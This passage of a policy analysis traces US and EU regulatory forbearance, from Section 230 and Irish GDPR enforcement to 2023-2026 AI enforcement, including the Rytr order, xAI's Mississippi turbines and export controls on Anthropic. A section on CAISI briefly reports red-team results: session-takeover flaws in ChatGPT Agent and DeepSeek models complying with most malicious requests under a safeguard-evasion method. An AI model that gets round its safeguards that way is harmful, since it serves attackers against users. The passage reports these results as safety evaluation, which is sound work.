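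Most other courts followed *Zeran*, which made the protection almost unconditional. In 2019, for example, an appeals court rejected a suit against the dating app Grindr by a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. The man had repeatedly complained to Grindr.

Congress took a different approach to copyright, where film studios and record companies had the power to demand conditions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 protects a company that hosts infringing material only if it meets certain duties:

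| | Section 230 | Copyright safe harbor for hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Most civil claims over other people's content | Copyright infringement by users |
| Duty after a valid complaint | None | Remove the material promptly |
| Other duties | Almost none | Name an agent to receive complaints and cut off repeat infringers |
| How a company loses protection | By helping to create the unlawful content | By failing to meet the conditions |

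A company can lose the copyright protection in practice. In 2018 an appeals court held that the internet provider Cox could not use a related part of the safe harbor because it had not seriously applied its policy against repeat infringers.

### The 1997 promise to hold back

Between these two laws, President Bill Clinton made restraint the general policy. On July 1, 1997, his White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which stated that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid "undue restrictions on electronic commerce." In it, the administration also asked other governments to impose no new taxes on the internet. Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow the framework's principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997) reported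 that Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act.

The framework mostly concerned rules that did not exist yet, so it resembles the option-value case for waiting, but it set no date for reviewing the results. On privacy, the government waited and gathered evidence but did not act on it. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed commercial websites and found that only 20 percent of a random sample even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. The commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress passed no general privacy law in the next two decades.

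### What the safe harbors achieved

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) makes the best-known case that law helped the region succeed, whereas most explanations focus on capital and education. Chander argued that American judges and legislators changed the law to promote internet companies, much as nineteenth-century judges had changed the common law to help industry. Europe and Asia imposed strict liability for intermediaries, rigid copyright rules and strong privacy limits, which in Chander's view held back their own entrepreneurs. In a later essay published by Project Liberty, Chander wrote that Section 230 had spurred more innovation than its sponsors could have imagined.

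The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge market with one main language. European law was also lenient in some respects. From 2000 an EU directive protected hosts that did not know about illegal material and removed it promptly once they learned of it, which is close to the American copyright rule. China held platforms responsible for what users posted and still produced giants such as Tencent, although it blocked many of their foreign competitors. Some American successes, including Amazon and eBay, started before Section 230 existed.

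Few quantitative studies come closer to isolating the effect of liability than a 2011 study by the economist Josh Lerner, which examined a 2008 court ruling that reduced the copyright risk of storing customers' recordings remotely. Lerner estimated that the ruling led to an additional $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture investment in American cloud computing companies over two and a half years, compared with the trend in Europe. This design is better than a simple comparison of countries, but it covers only one copyright ruling and does not directly test either safe harbor. A computer industry association commissioned the study.

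Forecasts of the economic harm from repeal are weaker evidence. In 2017 the consulting firm NERA estimated for the Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, that weakening the safe harbors would eliminate 425,000 jobs and reduce US output by $44 billion a year. The estimate depended on assumptions about how companies would respond, because nobody had observed such a change.

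Studies of harm have the same gap. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. This is good evidence about Facebook, but Facebook might have spread through colleges under a stricter liability law too. The copyright system causes a different kind of harm by rewarding companies for removing material without checking the complaint. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4 percent of the requests pointed to material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons.

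Section 230 took effect nationwide at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. The evidence suggests that lighter liability helped some online businesses grow, but it can't show how much of the industry's success, or of the harm on its platforms, would have occurred under a rule like the one for copyright.

### A temporary ban and a single amendment

The evidence that the leniency lasted is much clearer. In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, to protect a young industry. It renewed the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, passed several short extensions from 2014, and made the ban permanent in February 2016. By then almost nine in ten American adults used the internet. Congress has similarly extended the moratorium on passenger safety rules for spaceflight.

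Congress kept extending the ban without requiring evidence that it worked. States that already taxed internet access could continue at first, so they could be compared with states that did not. In 2004, the economists Bruce, Deskins and Fox reported no sign that these taxes had reduced internet use. Congress still ended the exception for those states in 2020. The ban had also lapsed for about a year from November 2003 without a rush of new taxes, so letting it expire would probably have done little damage. But voters would have blamed any legislator who let a new charge appear on their monthly bills, while the revenue lost to the ban was small and spread across state budgets.

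Section 230 has no expiry date, and Congress has narrowed its text for only one purpose. In April 2018 it removed the immunity for certain state prosecutions and civil lawsuits over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws five days before President Donald Trump signed the amendment.

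The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once in almost three years, preferring familiar charges such as racketeering and money laundering. It also reported that advertising for commercial sex had moved to sites abroad, making evidence harder for the police to obtain. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, 72 percent of 98 online respondents said the law had made their finances less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited respondents through its own networks, so the figures do not describe sex workers in general. They also combine the effects of the amendment with those of Backpage's closure.

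Some websites shut down far more than the amendment targeted. Craigslist closed its American personal ads in March 2018, before the amendment took effect, saying it could not risk its other services. Companies evidently took the new threat of prosecution seriously, even though prosecutors rarely carried it out. This counts against the idea that a long period of immunity makes companies ignore later rules. The amendment's poor results had more to do with its design than with the earlier immunity, and they gave opponents an argument against further amendments.

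### Why reversal became costly

Companies built their services assuming that users could publish immediately and nobody had to review each post. A large video site receives far more material than its staff could watch. Repealing Section 230 would expose the site to lawsuits over existing and future posts, and would also affect small forums that cannot afford lawyers. *Content Moderation in the United States and Europe* (Verveer, 2023) opens with a quotation describing the American internet as "built on more than two decades of reliance" on the law. Some writers call the growing burden of postponed rules "regulatory debt."

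Court precedent also made the leniency harder to undo. In 2006 the California Supreme Court acknowledged that the broad reading in *Zeran* had troubling consequences but held that any change had to come from Congress. The US Supreme Court heard its first major Section 230 case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, in 2023. At argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh referred to companies' warnings about damage to the digital economy and suggested that Congress was better placed to weigh them. The court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. One drawback of Deacon's formal kind of leniency is that it gives companies a legal right that courts will defend, whereas an official's promise not to prosecute does not.

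The government also wrote the policy into treaties. The trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that took effect in 2020 requires each country to provide similar protection for online services, with some exceptions. Repeal would therefore raise questions about American treaty obligations.

The companies that benefited had the means and motive to resist changes, but they sometimes stopped resisting. The Internet Association endorsed the Senate's version of the 2018 amendment after its sponsors softened the wording. Amazon spent years fighting demands that it collect state sales taxes, but by 2017 it collected them in every state with a sales tax. The following year, the Supreme Court overturned a 1992 precedent that had protected out-of-state sellers from having to collect the tax. Reversal became easier once the largest companies no longer gained much from the old rule.

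The law may have lasted for reasons other than companies blocking a better one. Many Republicans object that platforms remove too much content, while many Democrats object that they remove too little, so a majority that wants change may not agree on what to change. Legislators may also keep the law because they think it works. The EU kept its conditional protection when it rewrote its platform rules in 2022, which suggests that some form of safe harbor has merits beyond its political support.

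American courts have recently done more than Congress to narrow Section 230, mostly by allowing claims about product design. A Massachusetts court held that the law does not protect Meta from claims that Instagram's features injure children (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complained that judges had been gradually weakening the law for three or four years.

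On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that smaller services would now have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and might delete lawful speech to avoid them. Cope works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has long defended the law.

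Sixteen days after that ruling, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general who had accused it of harming children. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' use of its platforms and accept an independent auditor, without admitting wrongdoing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meta still relies on Section 230 elsewhere. In June it asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict over a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

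### Ireland: strict law, slow enforcement

Europe took nearly the opposite course on privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads most cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok chose Ireland, so enforcement against them depended heavily on the Irish Data Protection Commission.

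Ireland had a financial interest in keeping these companies. Ten corporate groups, most of them American, paid more than half of its corporation tax in 2022. The Irish government also went to court to avoid collecting up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, a case it lost in 2024. None of this proves that ministers told the data regulator, which is independent by law, to be lenient.

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98 percent of 164 major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The regulator counted differently and reported that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it had led since 2018. Many of those ended in an informal settlement with the person who complained, which can solve that person's problem without establishing whether the company broke the law.

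On May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints accusing Google and several Meta services of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The French authority fined Google €50 million within eight months. Ireland, which took over the Meta cases, announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram in January 2023. France had the easier task because it could decide alone, as Google's Irish office did not yet qualify as its main EU base, but this hardly explains a four-year difference.

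Other European authorities can object to an Irish draft and, if they can't agree, settle the matter by a vote. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2023 that they had overruled Ireland in three-quarters of its major European cases. The changes to the fines were large:

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
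| Facebook, advertising, January 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the US, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

Helen Dixon, who led the regulator until 2024, defended its record by arguing that the law was new, that Irish courts demanded careful procedures and that a rushed decision would fail on appeal. The regulator's budget had also been only €1.7 million in 2013, though it rose to €11.7 million by 2018. Ireland's share of European data-protection fines in 2022, about two-thirds by value, also supports her defense, although the other authorities had forced some of those fines upward.

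Lack of resources probably explains much of the early delay, but not why the Irish regulator proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers after completing its investigation. The regulator said that an order to stop the transfers was enough and a fine would be disproportionate, which may have been an honest legal judgment. It also asked an EU court to cancel an instruction to investigate Meta's data use further, saying it was protecting its independence from the other authorities. It lost that case in January 2025.

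Ireland's later decisions were tougher. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft. Appeals have delayed payment of most of the large fines, which weakens their deterrent effect. Still, Europe moved from almost no penalties to very large ones in about five years without changing companies' duties. The law had remained in force throughout, and authorities with less to lose than Ireland could vote to apply it. By contrast, Americans who wanted to hold platforms responsible for content shielded by Section 230 needed Congress or the courts to change the rule itself.

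### Text written by AI

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides. A chatbot composes new sentences, so the company that runs it may be the provider, which the statute defines as anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. Chris Cox, one of the law's two original sponsors, has said the law does not cover what ChatGPT itself writes, according to Reason. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues for extending the protection, drawing on rulings that treated content-neutral algorithms as merely passing along other people's posts. A chatbot depends on its training data and a user's request, but it usually does more than pass them along.

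In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued two rulings on the same day that show where Section 230's protection may end. Both cases involved scammers who inflated the prices of Chinese penny stocks and used Facebook ads to lure investors into buying them. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claim. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, the law protects an AI model's output only when it repeats someone else's material.

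In June the judge dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case anyway, because federal law bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements about securities. Their argument that Meta had helped make the statements got them past Section 230 but made the case subject to that bar. The March ruling also carries limited weight. It assumed that the investors' allegations were true and does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes.

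Judges have decided other chatbot cases under ordinary defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false accusations by Google's Bard chatbot (Claims Journal 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). A German court went further in June, ruling that the AI summaries above Google's search results are the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*).

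American courts are thus leaning against protection for AI-written text, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case early. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes the same trend. Harder cases will involve mixed content, such as the chatbot Grok's replies to users on the social network X. Lawfare points out that these replies may include both the platform's own output and other people's speech.

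Congress has not settled whether to keep Section 230 or whether it should protect AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny them that protection, but it failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected, Fortune (2025) reported. In December 2025, members of both chambers introduced bills to end Section 230 altogether. The House bill would end it on December 31, 2026, but BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. The Senate bill would end it two years after enactment, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). Cruz opposes full repeal because he expects platforms to censor more in response, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety*.

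*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that AI was an unusually prominent issue for voters. A House Democrat had already drafted a bill in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). No ruling like *Zeran* protects AI companies yet, so the new Congress could make them liable for their models' output without removing a protection that courts have firmly established.

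## AI enforcement in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, so federal officials who want to act against an AI company rely on older laws about consumer protection, air pollution and exports. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government, which was the closest the country came to a federal safety rule for frontier models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This was repeal rather than forbearance, because developers no longer had a reporting duty that officials could choose not to enforce.

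The FTC did most of the early enforcement. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. On September 25, 2024, it announced five cases against companies it accused of making false claims about AI or selling AI tools that helped others deceive people. One of those cases became the first test of the next administration's policy.

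### The Rytr consent order

Rytr sells an AI writing service that had a feature for writing customer reviews. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC alleged that the feature often added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed and let subscribers produce unlimited reviews. The FTC concluded that people were likely to use it only for posting fake reviews. On December 16, 2024, the commission approved a consent order that banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

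On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also told the commission to review investigations begun under Biden. This looks like forbearance as Holland defines it, since politicians were asking for leniency toward a whole class of companies before anyone had looked at the individual cases.

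The FTC first acted on the instruction on December 22, 2025, when it voted two to zero to set aside the Rytr order. Ferguson was chairman by then, and Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC gave two grounds, the main one legal. A company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. The FTC said this theory had been applied to suppliers of deceptive marketing material, sellers of inherently deceptive products, and companies that knew or had reason to know that their customers would break the law. It concluded that Rytr fitted none of these descriptions and that the complaint offered no other valid way to apply the theory. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, and it acknowledged a legitimate use, drafting a review for the customer to edit. The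 FTC also found that the complaint had not shown the substantial consumer injury that the law requires for an "unfair" practice.

The other ground was that the order unduly burdened innovation. The FTC derived this from its legal conclusion, reasoning that an order that corrected no violation could not benefit consumers, so any burden it placed on an AI company was undue.

The legal ground weakens the case for calling this forbearance. If Rytr broke no law, the FTC had no violation to overlook and was correcting a mistake. Ferguson had made the same argument in his dissent ten months before the Action Plan, when his party was in the minority, so the commission did not invent it to satisfy the White House. Three days before Trump took office, the outgoing majority had also issued an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The FTC left that order in place and cited it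 as an example of proper enforcement against an AI company.

No judge decided whether Rytr had broken the law. The company had settled, and it later agreed to the reversal, so nobody was left to defend the original order. Ferguson's dissent had already mixed legal argument with industrial policy, warning that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle." When the FTC announced the reversal, its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, spoke of promoting innovation in "America's most important industries." The commission might have reached the same legal view without the Action Plan, but it would have had less reason to reopen a settled case against a small company.

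The evidence of forbearance would be clearer if the FTC lifted an order while still accepting that the company had broken the law. Even so, Rytr's settlement was meant to last 20 years and lasted about one, which gave companies under similar orders a reason to ask for the same treatment.

### xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi

Officials' motives are clearer in a dispute over a power plant. Elon Musk's company xAI, part of SpaceX since early 2026, needed electricity quickly for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that runs its chatbot Grok. It installed trailer-mounted gas turbines without an air permit just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

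| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator tells xAI that the turbines need no permit |
| August to December 2025 | xAI installs 27 turbines |
| January 15, 2026 | The EPA publishes a rule that treats portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution |
| February 13, 2026 | The NAACP, a civil rights organization, gives notice that it intends to sue |
| March 10, 2026 | A state board approves 41 permanent turbines |
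| April 14, 2026 | The NAACP sues xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech |
| June 15, 2026 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the suit |
| October 19, 2026 | The judge lets the government join the case but not end it |
| October 30, 2026 | The judge refuses xAI's own request to dismiss the case |

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. To get the permit, the owner must use the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimated in its *Complaint* (2026) that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. Nitrogen oxides cause smog and aggravate asthma.

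Mississippi's regulator considered the turbines exempt because they sat on trailers, which made them "mobile," and would stay for less than 12 months. Local health officials in Memphis had earlier supported xAI's similar argument that turbines at its first data center needed no permit unless they stayed for more than a year, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. But under existing federal standards, a turbine counts as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle.

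The EPA restated that view in its January rule. It explained that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, as quoted in a letter to the agency from members of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. The rule took effect on March 16, according to the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The EPA was setting general policy, however, and brought no case against xAI. The same rule loosened limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the law firm Clark Hill, it also provided that temporary turbines would no longer count as stationary if the agency later adopted separate emission standards for them.

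The state's permit board, meanwhile, unanimously approved a larger plant, with 41 permanent turbines to replace the 27 unpermitted ones, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The vote came a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House, according to *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026), although the timing does not show that the White House influenced the vote. xAI had applied about seven months earlier, at roughly the time it began installing the temporary units. The state regulator, MDEQ, maintained in an agreed order with MZX Tech that pollution controls were "not required for mobile turbines" but credited the company with equipment that, by the manufacturer's specifications, could meet federal standards anyway. The NAACP (2026) and other groups appealed the new permit on April 9.

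Five days later the NAACP sued over the turbines already running. Private citizens can sue to enforce the Clean Air Act if they give 60 days' notice and the government is not already "diligently prosecuting" the violation. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

At that rate, a single violation lasting from August 1, 2025, to the end of October 2026 would cost about $57 million. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) gives that August date for the first installation. If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for the whole period, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion. The Associated Press puts the value of the data center at $20 billion. A company racing to build could treat the lower figure as a cost of doing business,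 so an order to switch off the turbines is the greater threat.

### The government joins xAI's side

The Justice Department argued in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, that penalties in such suits go to the US Treasury, and that private citizens therefore cannot seek penalties the government has decided to forgo. It also cited policy reasons, including American dominance in AI and the armed forces' dependence on Grok. In an attached declaration, a senior defense official described Grok as one of only three advanced models suitable for critical operations on classified networks and said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a recent operation.

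This is a clearer case of forbearance than the Rytr decision. The department noted that Mississippi had required no permit, but its request did not depend on the turbines being legal. It asked the judge to end the case because the government preferred not to enforce the law, and argued that she should not review its reasons. A staff shortage cannot explain the decision, since the department assigned at least half a dozen lawyers to stop another party from enforcing the law. Its motion also cited a December 2025 EPA memo that told enforcement staff to "properly consider Executive Orders," which suggests that the president's AI policy was meant to affect more than one case.

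The request would also have changed the meaning of forbearance, in which a government usually declines to act but leaves other people's legal rights alone. According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis by Harvard Law School's environmental program, the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private company to demand its dismissal. If the courts agreed, the government's goodwill would be enough to protect a company from enforcement under the act.

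Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on October 19. She held that the government had a right to join the case, but that no "fairly possible" reading of the act let it dismiss a citizen suit on its own, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP. The government had already tried to appeal in September, and an appeals court had refused to pause the case (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). On October 23 the government filed a formal claim against the NAACP, asking the judge to declare that the suit could not go forward over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)).

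A week later, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the company had relied on the state's July 2025 advice. The judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the advice did not bind the court. She also held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. She rejected the claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional because the plaintiffs were seeking redress for their own harm, not exercising the president's power.

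Under the doctrine Price describes, xAI had a better argument than most companies that rely on leniency, because officials had told it that its conduct was legal, not just that they wouldn't take action against it. But they were state officials interpreting a federally enforceable rule, and xAI was sued anyway. Their advice may still reduce any penalty, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider good-faith efforts to comply, and a company that asked its regulator first can claim to have made one. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

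The government's motive is also open to question. It described Grok as vital to national security, but Musk had been the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign, and SpaceX had gone public three days before the Justice Department stepped in (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). Heitz and colleagues found that political connections can reduce air-pollution penalties. Strategic importance and political connections would both favor leniency toward xAI, so separating their effects would require a comparable case involving an AI company that was useful to the armed forces but out of favor with the president.

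### The turn of June 2026

The armed forces had used Anthropic's models, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a risk to the military supply chain.

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Three days later the Justice Department asked the court in Mississippi to drop the case against xAI. Anthropic's models became available again on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

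Export controls are a powerful tool for this purpose. Under the 2018 law that governs them, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company transfers sensitive technology abroad, or even to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Congress exempted decisions under the law from most public comment requirements and from the usual route to judicial review. The department can therefore act within days, and a company has few ways to make it explain its decision.

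The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still withholding the details of the voluntary framework five months after the order. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of what a model can do might help attackers. But that would not justify withholding the procedure, such as who makes the decision, how long it takes and whether a company can appeal.

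The FTC had also begun a consumer-protection investigation during the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

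The investigation may be consistent with the Rytr decision. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and these could include companies that misdescribe their safeguards. The commission thus narrowed one legal theory while using another to investigate much larger companies. It has not accused either company of a violation, and investigations often end without a penalty.

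### Three explanations for the change

In June, the Commerce Department stopped one of the country's leading AI developers from selling its products, which may have restored the government's credibility. The theory of time inconsistency predicts that a state will be especially reluctant to take such action against a strategic company. A company that had concluded from 2025 that the government would leave AI alone had reason to reconsider.

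Yet fear of the government does not make its enforcement of safety rules credible, because a company has a reason to obey a rule only if obeying makes punishment less likely. Neither the order nor the export controls gave companies a published standard they could meet to keep a model on the market. Anthropic's rivals learned that the government could stop a release, but not which tests or safeguards would have kept it from doing so. They might respond by improving safety or by lobbying more.

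Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes what has emerged as licensing in practice. That description fits the events. The government asks for access before release, can block a company that proceeds without its approval, and has obtained restrictions from two leading developers. Such a system has advantages for safety, because the government can enforce its demands by withholding approval until a company meets them, as the FDA does with drugs. But Congress wrote the standard for drug approval into law, where drug companies can read it. A licensing system without published rules gives officials wide scope for favoritism, and a later administration could abandon it without telling anyone.

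Some of the pressure may also have been aimed at Anthropic. The government compelled Anthropic to act but only made a request of OpenAI, and it defended xAI in court that same week. But OpenAI also had to restrict a model, the FTC subpoenaed both companies, and Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, which would be a mild punishment if the government meant to punish it. The two withdrawn models may also have been more dangerous than others on the market. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot check whether the government treated similar models alike.

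These explanations are compatible. Officials might have had a genuine safety concern, improvised a licensing system in response, and been quicker to use force against a company they already distrusted. The evidence for an informal licensing system is the strongest because it depends on the government's actions rather than its motives.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission. He complained that officials had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

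The center's new duties included evaluating AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, developing voluntary standards and making testing agreements with companies. It was also to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

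CAISI thus resembles an agency with a dual mandate, but it cannot issue binding rules, fine a company or order a model off the market. Developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. By contrast, the AEC could refuse a reactor license, and the FAA can ground an aircraft. CAISI is closer to the NTSB, which also depends on others to act on its findings, but the NTSB can demand evidence by law and has no duty to promote airlines.

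The center's reliance on companies' consent may matter more than its promotional duty. If a developer can end the arrangement, the center has a reason to keep its criticism private and polite, even if its staff care only about safety. A law requiring developers to submit their models would remove that reason, even if the center's mission stayed the same.

The work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) so far reflects its mission both to test AI for safety and to promote American industry. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's researchers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. That same month CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent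 of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is useful safety information and also good publicity for American companies. CAISI's promotional mission gives it a reason to publish such a result promptly and to be slower with one that embarrasses a domestic company, although nothing public shows that it has held one back.

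The center's budget is $15 million, but it needs an estimated $84 million. That estimate depends on how much testing one thinks the center should do, but $15 million is little for examining models whose developers spend billions. As with the inspectorates Holland studied, it matters who keeps the agency small. The administration has made testing before release central to its policy, so this shortfall would leave the government dependent on companies' own results or on intelligence agencies' tests, which the public cannot see.

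The whole Commerce Department has this dual role. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to promote exports of American AI, and in June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic. An agency that promotes an industry can evidently also act harshly against one of that industry's leading companies. The multitask theory does little to explain the behavior of a department that acts on direct political instructions.

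### Did companies change their behavior?

Outsiders can check for pollution without relying on inspectors, much as Holland used water connections to count squatters' homes. A caption in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* says that the news organization Floodlight used a thermal camera on a drone to film xAI's turbines running nearly two weeks after the EPA restated that portable turbines need permits. The NAACP's lawyers say that xAI added turbines after receiving their notice in February. Their estimate of the nitrogen oxides the unpermitted plant could emit rose from more than 1,700 tons a year in April to more than 5,000 in October, which also suggests that the plant had grown.

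These figures come from xAI's opponents. If they are right, neither a federal rule nor the threat of a lawsuit changed what the company did. By then, the state had told xAI that it needed no permit, and the federal government was taking its side. The company may have acted as it did because it thought punishment unlikely, because it sincerely believed its lawyers, or because it valued a few months of computing power more than any likely fine.

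Anthropic and OpenAI did change their behavior, by withdrawing models or limiting a release. But they acted under direct pressure over particular products, so their compliance does not show whether either company became more careful about safety in general. Outsiders have no equivalent of a drone with a thermal camera for checking safety testing inside an AI company. A skipped test or a weak safeguard may stay hidden until a model causes harm or an employee reports it.

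The record is also too short, and too much else changed, to show that the leniency of 2025 weakened later enforcement. Only about 11 months passed between the Action Plan and the export controls. In that time the models became more capable, relations with Anthropic broke down, and officials in different departments pursued different aims. There was no federal safety rule for frontier models whose enforcement could be compared before and after.

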